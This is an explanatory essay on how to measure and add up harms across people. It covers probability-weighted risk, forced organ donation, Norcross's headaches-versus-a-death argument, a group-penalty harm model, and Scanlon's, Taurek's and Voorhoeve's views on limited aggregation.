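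In the second study, 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport said they would feel more responsible for the death of a child already in hospital than for the death of an unknown child whom a screening programme might have saved, although the chance of saving a life was 0.1 per cent in both cases. When Jenni and Loewenstein tested the four causes separately, the share of the group was again the only one with a noticeable effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, a later paper on the effect, notes that two other studies in the same journal issue found similar results. Jenni and Loewenstein admit that people may have thought a programme saving 25 out of 25 sounded more effective.

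If this explanation is right, concern should fall steadily as a fixed risk spreads from one person to two, three and then 100. That conflicts with probability weighting, which makes perceived harm rise once more than two people share the risk. Jenni and Loewenstein also cite economic research in which people would pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10 per cent chance of death as to avoid a 1 per cent chance. With the weights in the table, the larger risk counts for only 2.7 times as much.

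More recent evidence casts doubt on the effect, at least for donations. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment from 2007 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications. In a peer review, Feldman, a co-author of that replication, notes that a 2016 meta-analysis found a weak average correlation of 0.05, but that one of its largest studies, with 12,802 participants, found only 0.004. Feldman adds that when Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs of publication bias and estimated the average correlation at 0.002. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports on a preprint that reached a similar conclusion, that the effect failed to hold up in field experiments and in a registered report (a study that a journal accepts before the results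 are known).

Other researchers are more positive. *What Works to Increase Charitable Donations?*, a review of 21 earlier reviews, lists emphasising individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to raise money, but any publication bias in the original studies can carry over into such a review. In the five experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people feel more but didn't increase their donations, which may help explain why the effect seems so familiar.

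These studies test whether people give more to an identified person, not whether people care more when a policy saves a larger share of those at risk, so Jenni and Loewenstein's main finding could still be true. But the evidence for it comes from small studies done in the 1990s.

### Should policy take account of public fear?

Even if weighting describes people's reactions correctly, it doesn't follow that governments should minimise perceived harm. Heidari and colleagues explicitly do not recommend any way of allocating risk. They note that experts disagree about whether policy should respond to mistaken perceptions. Some think this is foolish, while others think it reasonable to count the "psychic benefits" of protecting people against "imaginary" risks.

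The case for counting fear is that it affects people's lives whether or not it is accurate. Nixon told Congress that the draft made it hard for young men to plan their education, careers and marriages. A man who was never called up could still have put off a wedding or turned down a job, and he would have suffered these losses even if he had judged the odds perfectly.

But this is a reason to count the disruption itself, which probability weights don't measure. Researchers infer the weights from how people choose between gambles, not from how much they worry. If the government held a lottery among 100 men and announced the result the same afternoon, nobody would have long to worry, yet the perceived total would still be 6.73. If the problem is that people misjudge the risk, explaining the risk to them may help, and it doesn't require anyone else to bear more of it.

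Minimising perceived harm is also dangerous when the total harm can change. A policymaker who followed this rule would harm six people for certain to avoid a lottery that harms one of 100 people, because the lottery has a perceived harm of 6.73. Heidari and colleagues' framework assumes a fixed total, and they exclude cases such as killing one person for organs that would save five, where concentrating the harm reduces it. Beckers and colleagues nevertheless include probability weighting in their causal definition of harm.

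When the number of victims is fixed, reducing fear adds none, but somebody still has to bear the risk. In the coin toss, two people each face a 50 per cent chance of harm so that 98 others can stop worrying about a 1 per cent chance. Those two have good reason to complain, whether or not being identified gives a victim a stronger moral claim. Nixon said that the government "bears a moral obligation to spread the risk of induction equally" among eligible men. His reform reduced the uncertainty and kept to that principle, because every man was to spend one year in the pool.

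## Forced organ donation, and one death against many headaches

A military draft harms a set number of people, and the government only decides who bears the risk. Other policies sacrifice one person to help many, so the choice of policy also changes how much harm there is. Beckers and colleagues discuss two such cases. They think adding up the harms to individuals gives the right answer in the first case, but that the sum needs correcting in the second.

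### From one person's harm to society's

Their measure of harm to one person compares her outcome with a default level of wellbeing and with what she could have had instead. Suppose an action causes an outcome worth u to her, an alternative would have led to one worth u′, and the default level is d. Then

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure any of them gives. An action that did not cause the outcome does no harm.

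Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a restaurant tip. Alice's bill is $100, a normal tip is 20 per cent, and the waiter's wellbeing is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most he could have received. If she has $30 and leaves $20, she does no harm, although he would have preferred $30.

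When the outcome is uncertain, they use her expected harm, with or without probability weights. They see several problems with simply adding up everyone's expected harm. Summing counts a unit of harm to one person as much as a unit to anyone else. It also takes no account of who the victims are. They think we would feel quite differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 if the victims were all poor African-Americans than if they were picked by chance. Summing also treats harm that is certain to fall on one person the same as a lottery among many, the problem that led Heidari and colleagues to use probability weights.

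### Billy and the five patients

Five hospital patients each need a different organ (a heart, a liver, a kidney, a lung or a pancreas) and will die without it. The only available organs belong to Billy, a healthy man walking past the hospital. If the hospital kidnaps Billy and takes his organs, he will die and the five will live. A rule that maximises expected utility seems to recommend this, since five lives are worth more than one.

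Beckers and colleagues think even the plain sum of harms avoids this conclusion if we choose the right default. They take the default to be that Billy and the patients "continue in their current state of health". Killing Billy clearly harms him, but they say leaving him alone harms nobody, so it is the less harmful choice.

This doesn't follow from their own definition. The patients are alive now, and if the hospital leaves Billy alone they will die, which puts them below their current state of health. The hospital's decision also causes their deaths in the relevant sense, because the transplants would have saved them. The hospital merely fails to act, but Beckers and colleagues say in their earlier paper that failing to act can cause harm, and give the example of someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't.

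Suppose that death is worth 0, Billy's health 1, a patient's present condition 0.4 and life after a transplant 0.8. The result depends on the default for the patients:

| Default level for each patient | Harm if the hospital kills Billy | Harm if it leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Present condition (0.4) | 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 |
| Full health (1) | 1 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| Death (0) | 1 | 0 |

With the default that Beckers and colleagues describe, killing Billy does less harm whenever the patients' present condition is worth more than 0.2. They get the verdict they want only with the default in the last row, which is what will happen to each patient if nobody intervenes.

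But this is like the no-treatment default for which they criticise Richens and colleagues, and it faces the same objection. Suppose a donor has just died and the hospital lets his organs go to waste. If the default for the five patients is death, the hospital has not harmed them.

Beckers and colleagues let the default depend on context, so it could differ between the two cases. Patients may have a claim to a dead donor's organs but not to Billy's, so the default could be that they live in the first case and die in the second. This would give plausible answers in both cases. However, we would have to decide what the patients are entitled to before we could measure the harm, and that decision would largely determine the result.

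It may be better to keep the prohibition on killing Billy out of the measure of harm. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) points out that people who believe in moral restrictions on killing can accept that a killing would have a better outcome and still hold that it is wrong. They could say this about Billy whatever the totals are. Norcross is more interested in consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and can't give this answer.

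### Agnes and the billion headaches

A year later, in *Great Harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) imagined a billion people about to have a moderately severe headache for 24 hours. No medicine will help, but the headaches have no side effects. In a remote village, a young woman called Agnes will die of a fever unless a passing traveller gives her antibiotics. For some reason, the billion people will escape their headaches only if she dies.

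Almost everyone thinks the traveller should save her. Many people would also accept a general principle, which Norcross calls "Worse": other things being equal, one premature death is worse than any number of moderate day-long headaches. He argues that most of us are committed to rejecting this principle, because we accept two others:

- **Risk.** It is better that one person dies than that five million people each face a one in a million risk of death.
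- **Many headaches.** It is better that five million people each face a one in a million risk of death than that they each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

The first looks sensible because five million such risks add up to five expected deaths. If the risks are independent, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least two people will die. The second fits how people behave, since they often take small risks to avoid pain or inconvenience.

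Together, the principles imply that one death is better than five million headaches, if "better than" is *transitive*, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who accepts both principles and Worse has a circle of judgements, like the health service choosing among three tuberculosis treatments. Beckers and colleagues present the case as such a circle, but Norcross uses it to argue for giving up Worse.

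### Driving to the pharmacy, and poison gas

Beckers and colleagues reply that the circle is an illusion. By their account, Norcross supports the first principle by imagining a city of five million people who run a small risk of dying from a poisonous gas. He supports the second by imagining five million people who each drive out to buy headache medicine, at a one in a million risk of a fatal crash.

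People have driven many times without being killed, so they treat the risk as roughly zero. They have only read about the gas, and because the danger is unfamiliar, they exaggerate its small probability. Beckers and colleagues conclude that people are comparing the headaches with the risk of driving, but the single death with the risk from the gas. The drivers' total harm is less than that of the headaches if driving gets a weight close to zero, and the gas's total harm is more than one death if the gas gets a high weight.

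This may explain how people react to the two stories, but the weights can differ greatly from the actual risks. With the values used earlier for the draft, a one in a million risk has a weight of about 0.004, so the gas would count as about 20,000 deaths and the driving as none. The expected number of deaths is five in each case.

The gas judgement holds without the exaggeration, because five expected deaths are already worse than one. So the reply depends on the claim that people would rather drive than have a headache only because they ignore the danger. That seems unlikely. Someone with 40 years left who accepts a one in a million risk of death loses about 21 minutes of life on average. She could know the exact risk and still reasonably prefer it to 24 hours of pain.

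We can also test both principles with the same risk. Suppose a pill cures the headache and kills one user in a million. Most people would probably take it, and if five million do, about five will die. Someone who thinks it is better for one person to die than for those five million to take that risk accepts Norcross's two principles without switching between familiar and unfamiliar dangers.

Beckers and colleagues suspect that underweighting may sometimes reflect a value rather than a mistake. Being able to drive to the pharmacy is part of a normal life, so people may be prepared to accept more risk for it than for living near a factory that produces poisonous gas. This is a better answer to a moral argument because it gives a reason for treating the two risks differently. But Norcross's principles apply when other things are equal. If the freedom to drive is valuable in itself, we should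 count it as a separate benefit, and the risk of death is unchanged.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack. Beckers and colleagues use this as an example of overweighting, and cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that the switch to driving led to a significant increase in deaths. They accept that policymakers will have to decide how far to follow people's actual reactions. Norcross's argument is about what would be better, so a reply must address which risks people *should* accept.

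One such reply would reject the second principle on ex post grounds, because about five of the people who take the pill will die, and dying is far worse for each of them than a headache. This reply preserves Worse, but it also implies that it would be better if all five million put up with their headaches, even though each would rather take the pill.

### From a death to a headache in small steps

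Norcross's earlier paper reaches the same conclusion without mentioning probabilities, so appealing to probability weighting can't rebut its argument. Norcross starts with a claim that nearly everyone will reject, that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. That would make one mild ankle sprain worse than billions of headaches. If we reject the claim, enough headaches must be able to outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can presumably outweigh a broken ankle, and so on up through worse injuries, until enough mutilations outweigh a death. If "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches must also outweigh a death.

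Someone who wants to avoid this conclusion could deny one of the steps. The most natural one to deny is the step from death to the next-worst harm, since death might be worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross asks whether anyone can honestly believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. He finds it even less plausible to deny a step between two lesser harms.

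The philosopher Dale Dorsey proposes a threshold based on people's life projects, where any harm that interferes with such a project is worse than any number of harms that don't. In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2018) argues that thresholds of this sort are broadly implausible. One difficulty is that an injury that barely interferes with one person's life project would count as worse than injuries to a billion people that almost interfere with theirs.

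The alternative is to deny transitivity. Norcross imagines a runaway three-car trolley to show what this would involve. The driver can send all three cars down the same track, causing one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches, depending on the track. If he does nothing, one car will go down each track and all three harms will happen. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver chooses, another would have been better, and doing nothing is worst of all.

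Norcross also considers arguments that transitivity fails for pain. Warren Quinn imagined a man attached to a device that delivers an electric current. The man is offered $10,000 for each of 1,000 increases in the current, each too small to feel. He accepts every time, but at the highest setting he is in such agony that he would return all the money to go back to zero. Quinn thinks each increase leaves the man no less comfortable. Norcross replies that the man is screaming at setting 1,000 but not at zero, so at least some of the increases must make a difference, even if he can't notice it.

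Another argument, by Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, uses a series of very long lives. The first includes two years of torture. Each later life has slightly milder pain for twice as long, and seems worse than the one before. The last has only a mildly annoying hangnail for millions of years, yet it seems better than the first. Temkin suggests that two years of torture might score 7 for badness, while a hangnail can't score more than 1, however long it lasts. Norcross points out that if each life really is worse than the one before, the scores must rise at every step, so they can't start at 7 and end at 1 or less.

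His final argument is that most people already accept a trade of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States, and the main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers. Few people think the government is morally obliged to impose one. Anyone who does would also have to consider a limit of 40 or 30 miles per hour, or a ban on private cars.

### A penalty for singling out a group

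Beckers and colleagues have another way to explain why Agnes seems to matter more than the headaches. Her death puts all of the harm on one person, and they think of her as the smallest possible case of an identifiable group. Their *collective utility model* adds a penalty when a policy harms such a group disproportionately. The modeller has to supply three things:

- a list, G, of the groups to protect, drawn up in advance
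- a threshold, β, for how far a group's average harm may exceed the population's average
- a penalty, α, for exceeding it

A policy's score is the sum of everyone's expected harm, plus α if any group on the list is over the threshold. Lower scores are better. The groups can fall outside the categories familiar from discrimination law, such as ethnicity. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a new freeway that mainly harms one racially integrated, middle-class neighbourhood.

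Take a policy that does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Suppose that G contains ten neighbourhoods of 10,000 people each and β is 0.05. Ignoring probability weights for the moment, the scores are:

| Who is harmed | Average harm in the neighbourhood | Average harm in the population | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people picked at random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |
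| 1,000 people in one neighbourhood | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1,000 + α |

So α is the amount of extra harm worth accepting to avoid singling out a group. If α is 200, spreading the harm at random is better as long as it harms fewer than 1,200 people.

Because of the threshold, the penalty applies either in full or not at all. If 600 of the 1,000 victims live in the neighbourhood, its average is 0.06, exactly 0.05 above the population's, and there is no penalty. If 601 live there, the full penalty applies, and the score is the same if all 1,000 do.

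The penalty is also the same whether a policy singles out one group or many. Suppose a policy harms 1,400 people, and 700 of them have to be in one neighbourhood. The average harm there is 0.07, against 0.014 for the population, which puts the neighbourhood over the threshold. The government could spread the other 700 harms over the rest of the city or put them all in a second neighbourhood. Both policies score 1,400 + α, although the second singles out two groups instead of one.

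Harming more people can even improve the score. If all 1,000 victims live in one neighbourhood, harming another 4,000 people elsewhere would raise the population's average to 0.05 and remove the penalty. If α is above 4,000, the policy that harms 5,000 people scores better, though nobody in the neighbourhood is better off.

Probability weighting works against the penalty. With the same weights as before, a 1 per cent risk for 100,000 people counts as about 6,700 units of harm, while a 10 per cent risk for 10,000 people counts as about 1,800. The concentrated policy now looks much better, and α has to be above about 4,900 to reverse this. The weighted total also depends on how finely the modeller divides up the possibilities. Suppose a person has a 1 per cent chance of harm, with a weight of 0.067. If the modeller adds an irrelevant coin toss, that chance becomes two possibilities of 0.5 per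 cent each, and their weights add up to 0.104.

### Can the penalty protect Agnes or Billy?

Suppose each individual is on the list of protected groups, a death counts as 1 and a headache counts as a millionth of a death. Agnes's death scores 1 + α. Headaches shared equally by everyone carry no penalty, so their score is the number of headaches divided by a million. If α is 9, ten million headaches are as bad as her death, and more than that are worse. For her death to be worse than the billion headaches in Norcross's story, α would have to be above 999.

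A modeller who knows the size of the population can choose an α high enough to protect Agnes. But Worse applies to *any* number of headaches, so no finite α can satisfy it. Norcross's conclusion still holds in the model, but it takes a larger number of headaches.

Beckers and colleagues say that we can set α high enough that a policy which harms no identifiable group disproportionately always beats one that does. That would be a terrible idea if the list of groups includes single individuals. Suppose one policy kills a single named person in a city of 100,000, and another kills everybody. Killing everybody scores 100,000 with no penalty, because no group is worse off than average, while killing one person scores 1 + α. If α is 100,000 or more, killing the whole city ranks as the better policy.

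In the expanded version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues suggest that Billy could also be treated as a protected group, and that the list of protected groups might include every set of up to five people. But the five patients are also such a set. If their deaths count as harm, as the definition implies when the default is their present condition, leaving Billy alone puts them over the threshold too. Counting each death as 1, killing Billy scores 1 + α and leaving him alone scores 5 + α. The penalty α is the same in both scores, so under the model the hospital should kill him. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that when every policy singles out some group, the model reduces to comparing plain sums.

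### Choosing the victim by lottery

The model measures each person's *expected* harm, so a lottery can avoid the penalty. If the hospital draws one donor at random from 100,000 healthy people, each of them has an expected harm of 0.00001. Nobody's expected harm is far above the average, so the score is 1, lower than for killing Billy or for letting the patients die. Yet the hospital will certainly kill somebody, and that person will lose as much as Billy would have.

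The same trick works for groups. A government could pick one of the ten neighbourhoods at random and put all 1,000 harms there. Before the draw, every resident has an expected harm of 0.01, so the model applies no penalty. After the draw, the result is the same as under the concentrated policy that the model was meant to discourage.

Norcross doubts that it matters whether we can identify the victims. He imagines a disaster that leaves only a handful of survivors in New York. In one version, the governor has the survivors rounded up, records their names and kills them. In the other, he drops a hydrogen bomb on the city, so nobody will ever know who they were. Both acts are wrong at least partly because people die who would otherwise have lived, whether or not anyone knows their names.

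This is a good reason not to ignore the victim of a lottery, but it doesn't show that lotteries are pointless. Giving everyone an equal chance may be the fairest way to choose who suffers an unavoidable harm. In the organ case, the hospital can avoid harming the donor, and a fair draw doesn't make it permissible to kill him.

The modeller could instead check for disproportionate harm after each possible result of the draw and average the penalties. That would penalise the lottery between neighbourhoods, because one of them always ends up with all the harm. Picking 1,000 people at random from the whole city would still avoid a penalty, since each neighbourhood would have about 100 victims. This method would not work for protected individuals, because every death leaves one person far worse off than average, so a random death would receive the same penalty as deliberately choosing Billy.

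## One injured worker against millions of television viewers

Enough headaches will outweigh Agnes's death no matter how large Beckers and colleagues make their penalty. Philosophers who think no number of headaches should outweigh her death usually reject adding harms across people.

### Jones in the transmitter room

The best-known example comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Bertram (2006) quotes it in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Heavy equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm. It has crushed his hand and keeps giving him agonising electric shocks. His rescuers can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with a large audience. The match has an hour left, and waiting would not make his injury worse.

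Suppose an hour of these shocks is a million times as bad as missing fifteen minutes of football. If we add up the losses, the rescuers should free Jones when 900,000 people watch and leave him there when two million are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however large the audience. Bertram jokes that some Harvard philosophers might do so, but he thinks the example fails as an appeal to common moral convictions.

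Scanlon's verdict fits *anti-aggregationism*, the view that we should compare people's claims one by one and never sum them. Jones's complaint of up to an hour of agony is stronger than any one viewer's complaint of missing fifteen minutes. A bigger audience adds more of these small complaints without making any of them stronger.

### Taurek's coin

The same reasoning has a more surprising result when everyone stands to lose the same thing. In the main example in *Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek, 1977), retold in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor, 2006), David needs all of a life-saving drug, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Most of us would give it to the five, but Taurek denies that their number is a reason to do so. He says he would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, though he doesn't present this as a duty.

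In one of his arguments, he asks for whom five deaths are worse than one. David's death is worse for David, and each of the other deaths is worse for the person who dies, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's.

Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, sets out this argument for a case where a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm:

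- If the choice belonged to the man who might lose his arm, he could permissibly save the arm.
- What the rescuer ought to do must be the same as what that man ought to do.
- So it can't be true that the rescuer ought to save the life.

The second premise looks false. The man would be giving up his own arm, and morality plausibly lets people give some extra weight to their own bodies. A rescuer with nothing at stake can't appeal to that permission.

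Parfit's reply to the coin toss is probably the strongest, because it starts from the equality that Taurek wants to respect. We save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Five deaths can then be worse than one, even though each of the five loses only as much as David would.

Taurek could answer that giving people equal chances is also a way of treating them equally. But he would toss the same coin for David against one other person, five or a million, so everyone after the first makes no difference to what happens. Lawlor thinks a coin toss may be right when a million people are on one side and a million and one on the other, because a fair chance for everybody can be worth more than one extra life. The numbers still count on this view, because the value of a fair chance has to outweigh the extra life.

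### The strongest individual objection

Scanlon rejects summing but also wants to save the five. His theory, *contractualism*, holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can't pool their objections, so to test a principle we compare the strongest objection any one person has to it with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives.

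Jones can reasonably reject a principle that requires the rescuers to wait for the final whistle, because his objection to waiting outweighs the objection to acting now, which is at most that of one disappointed viewer. For the same reason, no viewer can reasonably reject a principle that requires the rescuers to act now.

In the case of David and the five, the test seems to lead back to Taurek's view, because David's objection to dying is as strong as that of any one of the others. Scanlon treats the extra people as tie-breakers. Suppose only David and Ann need the drug, so their claims balance. Then Bob needs it too, and the rescuer can save him together with Ann. If she still tosses a coin, she does just what she would have done without him. Bob can object that she is not giving his life the same moral force as David's or Ann's. David's claim has already had its full effect by balancing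 Ann's, so the rescuer should save Ann and Bob.

This argument depends on what it means for a person to make a difference. Doggett tries to define this in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments against Taurek*. When Alan alone needs medicine and you can easily give it to him, he makes a difference because his presence obliges you to act. But by that standard Bob also makes a difference under the coin rule, since you would have owed him the medicine if nobody else had needed it.

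Some also suspect that Scanlon has brought summing back in. Bob only ties with David when the two are compared alone, so he tips the balance only because Ann is on his side. Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that the philosopher Michael Otsuka and others have criticised Scanlon's use of the argument in this case.

Even if tie-breaking works, it applies only to ties. It can't explain why a rescuer should save a thousand people's legs instead of one life, because the dying person has a stronger objection than anyone who would lose a leg. It also needs some limit on what can break a tie. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines a choice between saving two dying people, where saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat. She thinks a sore throat is too trivial to decide who survives.

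Scanlon accepts that the number of people who suffer a lesser harm can matter if that harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Tomlin remarks that Scanlon then has to fit this into a theory that compares objections one at a time.

### Counting only the relevant claims

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned the idea of relevance into a procedure, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It is the most worked-out form of *limited aggregation*, the view that we may sum claims only if they are close enough in strength to the strongest claim against them:

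1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. Add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

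To see how this works, take the exchange rates that Hart (2024) uses in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Two lost fingers match one lost limb, two lost limbs match one case of paraplegia, and two cases of paraplegia match one death. This gives strengths of 1 for a finger, 2 for a limb, 4 for paraplegia and 8 for a death. Say that a claim is relevant if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim, and that a headache is a millionth as bad as a death. A rescuer can save either one life or one of these groups:

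| Group competing with one death | Plain sum | Relevant to a death? | Sum that counts | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people losing a limb | 6 | Yes | 6 | The one life |
| 5 people losing a limb | 10 | Yes | 10 | The limbs |
| 1,000 people losing a finger | 1,000 | No | 0 | The one life |
| A billion people with a headache | 8,000 | No | 0 | The one life |

If we added up all the harms, the headaches would be as bad as a thousand deaths. Here they are given no weight, and that would be true even if there were ten times as many.

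The quarter is only an example figure, so step 4 needs a reason for where it draws the line. Voorhoeve (2015) offers a test in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*. A claim is relevant if, imagining yourself in the claimant's place and caring about your own interests as much as morality allows, you could put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, a woman may use her own medicine to avoid paraplegia rather than to save a stranger's life, but she must give it to the stranger if it would only spare her a headache.

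This is close to the first premise of Taurek's argument about the arm. Voorhoeve agrees that people may favour themselves within limits, but he uses those limits to decide which claims a rescuer should add up, rather than inferring that she may favour whomever she likes. In Jones's case, no viewer could decently insist on watching the next fifteen minutes while Jones suffered, so the rescuer should not add up the viewers' claims.

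In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar accepts the link with duties of rescue but thinks those duties can depend on how many people can be saved. If giving up both my legs would save enough other people from losing one leg each, I may be required to do it. So on his version, a person can lose her claim because of what a whole group has at stake, even if no member has as much to lose as she does.

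The evidence that most people share Voorhoeve's intuitions is suggestive but limited. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether some number of cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death, and whether some number of headaches could:

| Could enough of them outweigh one death? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
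| Paraplegia yes, headaches no | 63.9% |
| Neither | 31.2% |
| Both | 4.1% |
| Headaches yes, paraplegia no | 0.8% |

As Voorhoeve says, the sample is unlikely to be typical even of philosophers. He also points to Oregon, where officials ranked treatments in 1990 for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They recommended capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. That outrage counts against simply adding up benefits, but people who reject all summing would have been just as angry.

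The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that public health systems everywhere spend money on minor ailments while people die of serious ones, and that hardly anybody complains. Voorhoeve replies that an untreated cold sometimes turns into a dangerous lung infection, and that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that also treats their minor ailments. If so, treating colds doesn't always take money away from saving lives. He accepts that, on his view, treating colds is wrong when it does.

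### From limbs to fingers, and back to the death

Relevance depends on which claims are competing, and this can make choices circular. With the strengths above, a rescuer who can help only one of two groups should choose as follows:

- five limbs over one death (10 against 8)
- eleven fingers over five limbs (11 against 10)
- one death over eleven fingers (because a finger is not relevant to a death)

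A longer chain of small steps would reach down to headaches. Each harm in the chain would be relevant to the next, but the last would be irrelevant to the first. Norcross used such a chain to argue that enough headaches must be worse than a death.

How serious the problem is depends on whether limited aggregation is a theory of which outcomes are better or of whom we ought to save. The philosopher Larry Temkin applies it to outcomes, so he has to consider denying that "better than" is transitive, which Tomlin calls a significant bullet to bite. Scanlon, Kamm and Voorhoeve apply it to whom we ought to save, and Tomlin thinks there is much less reason to expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive. Even utilitarians, who add up everything, can have circular choices of this kind.

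Suppose you have to choose between candidates A, B and C for some good. Everyone else would be happiest if A got it, then B, then C. But C would be so miserable at losing to A in particular that this misery would outweigh everyone else's preference for A over C. A utilitarian should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. She can explain this by treating choosing A and upsetting C as a different option from choosing A over B. Voorhoeve can likewise say that saving fingers while somebody dies is a different option from saving fingers while others lose limbs. Koch and colleagues defended circular preferences among tuberculosis treatments in a similar way.

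If the rescuer can help any one of the three groups, she should save the five limbs, because the dying person's claim makes the fingers irrelevant. If the dying person were beyond help, the fingers would count again and she should save them instead. The option of saving the dying person therefore changes her choice between the limbs and the fingers, even though she doesn't take it. Critics find this baffling, because it means she should try to find out whether the dying person can be saved while already knowing that she won't save him.

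Voorhoeve replies with an example. You have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker, which would be generous but is not required, and you decide to keep living alone. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you once promised him he could. You may not turn him away just to protect your privacy, but you may do so to house the asylum seeker. So you take in the asylum seeker, and the friend's request has changed what you do even though you refuse it.

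The story shows that an option can sensibly matter without being chosen, but it is less clear that the dying man gains anything from this. The promise rules out living alone because it gives the friend a right against you that privacy can't override. In the rescue, the dying man's claim rules out saving the fingers, but five strangers benefit. Voorhoeve and Kamm say it would be disrespectful to let him die for something trivial by comparison. This has some force, though he might not care much what he was left to die for.

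### A lifeboat that turns around

In all these cases, everyone in a group has the same claim. Tomlin shows that groups with mixed claims create a worse problem, because the "strongest competing claim" in step 4 could mean either the strongest claim in the whole situation or the strongest claim on the other side.

A lifeboat is heading for 100 people who will each lose a finger if it doesn't reach them, leaving ten others who will each lose a limb. If a finger counts as 1, a limb as 2 and a death as 8, the crew is right to do this, by 100 to 20. The crew then learn that someone among the 100 is dying, and they row harder because they can now save a life as well. But with a death at stake, the fingers no longer count. The comparison is now 8 against 20, so the crew should turn the boat around. Saving the dying person is now less urgent for them than saving the 100 fingers would have been without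 him.

Voorhoeve's appeal to respect won't help here. It would be strange to show respect for a dying man by rowing away from him.

The other reading avoids this. The fingers compete only with the limbs on the other side, so they still count, and the crew keep going. But this reading can give equal claims unequal weight. Suppose the choice is between one death and five limbs, and the five limbs win by 10 to 8. Add three people about to lose a finger to the dying person's side, and a billion people about to lose a finger to the other. The three count because they compete only with limbs, while the billion do not because they compete with a death. The dying person's side now wins by 11 to 10, so the rescuer should switch to it.

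Tomlin tries two more complicated rules and finds that each also makes a group less worth saving when somebody joins it. He suspects that no rule of this type can avoid both problems.

Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, suggests a more modest view. If one person's claim is much stronger than that of anyone whose interests conflict with hers, we should satisfy it. Otherwise we should produce the best outcome, which may simply be the one with the greatest sum. Losing a limb is serious enough to weigh against a death, so the dying person's claim in Tomlin's examples is not much stronger than the competing claims, and ordinary addition gives the sensible answer in both. Taken literally, though, this view protects a dying person only until someone with a moderately serious problem joins the other side. It implies that we should save one life rather than prevent a billion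 headaches, but let that person die if we could instead prevent the headaches and save someone else's limb.

### Merging hospital wards

The philosopher Joe Horton presents limited aggregation with what he calls a "fatal dilemma". Hart retells it with hospital wards. A hospital can treat only one ward out of each pair:

| Choice | First ward | Second ward | Which to treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A: 1 death (8) | B: 5 limbs (10) | B |
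| C or D | C: 100 cases of paraplegia (400) | D: 1,000 fingers (1,000) | D |

Now suppose the hospital merges A with C and B with D, and can treat only one of the two merged wards. Hart thinks it should treat A and C, even though each of them lost when compared separately. Treating B and D would leave someone to die, and the only relevant claims in favor of doing so are five limbs, which the hundred cases of paraplegia far outweigh.

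The hospital could avoid this reversal by treating B and D instead, but it would then reverse a different pair of verdicts. When the wards are compared separately, the death in A outweighs the fingers in D, and the paraplegia in C outweighs the limbs in B. Whichever merged ward the hospital treats, the decision can be divided into two choices that both favor the patients in the other one. Hart concludes that no version of limited aggregation can escape this problem.

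He thinks a good version can and must escape another part of the dilemma. A hospital that can either prevent one death or save a thousand fingers should prevent the death. Then 100 cases of paraplegia are added to the side with the death, and five limbs to the side with the fingers. One proposed method compares the strongest claims first. The five limbs outweigh the death, so the death no longer stops the fingers from counting, and the fingers then outweigh the paraplegia. Under this method, the hospital should switch to saving the limbs and fingers, even though more people, with worse injuries, were added to the side it abandons.

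Hart instead proposes matching each claim against the closest relevant claim on the other side. The five lost limbs slightly more than cancel three of the cases of paraplegia. Nothing is left to outweigh the death, the fingers stay irrelevant, and the hospital doesn't switch. He argues that this is also more respectful, because it is easier to justify leaving a person paraplegic by pointing to others who would have been paralysed or lost a limb than by pointing to people who would have lost a finger.

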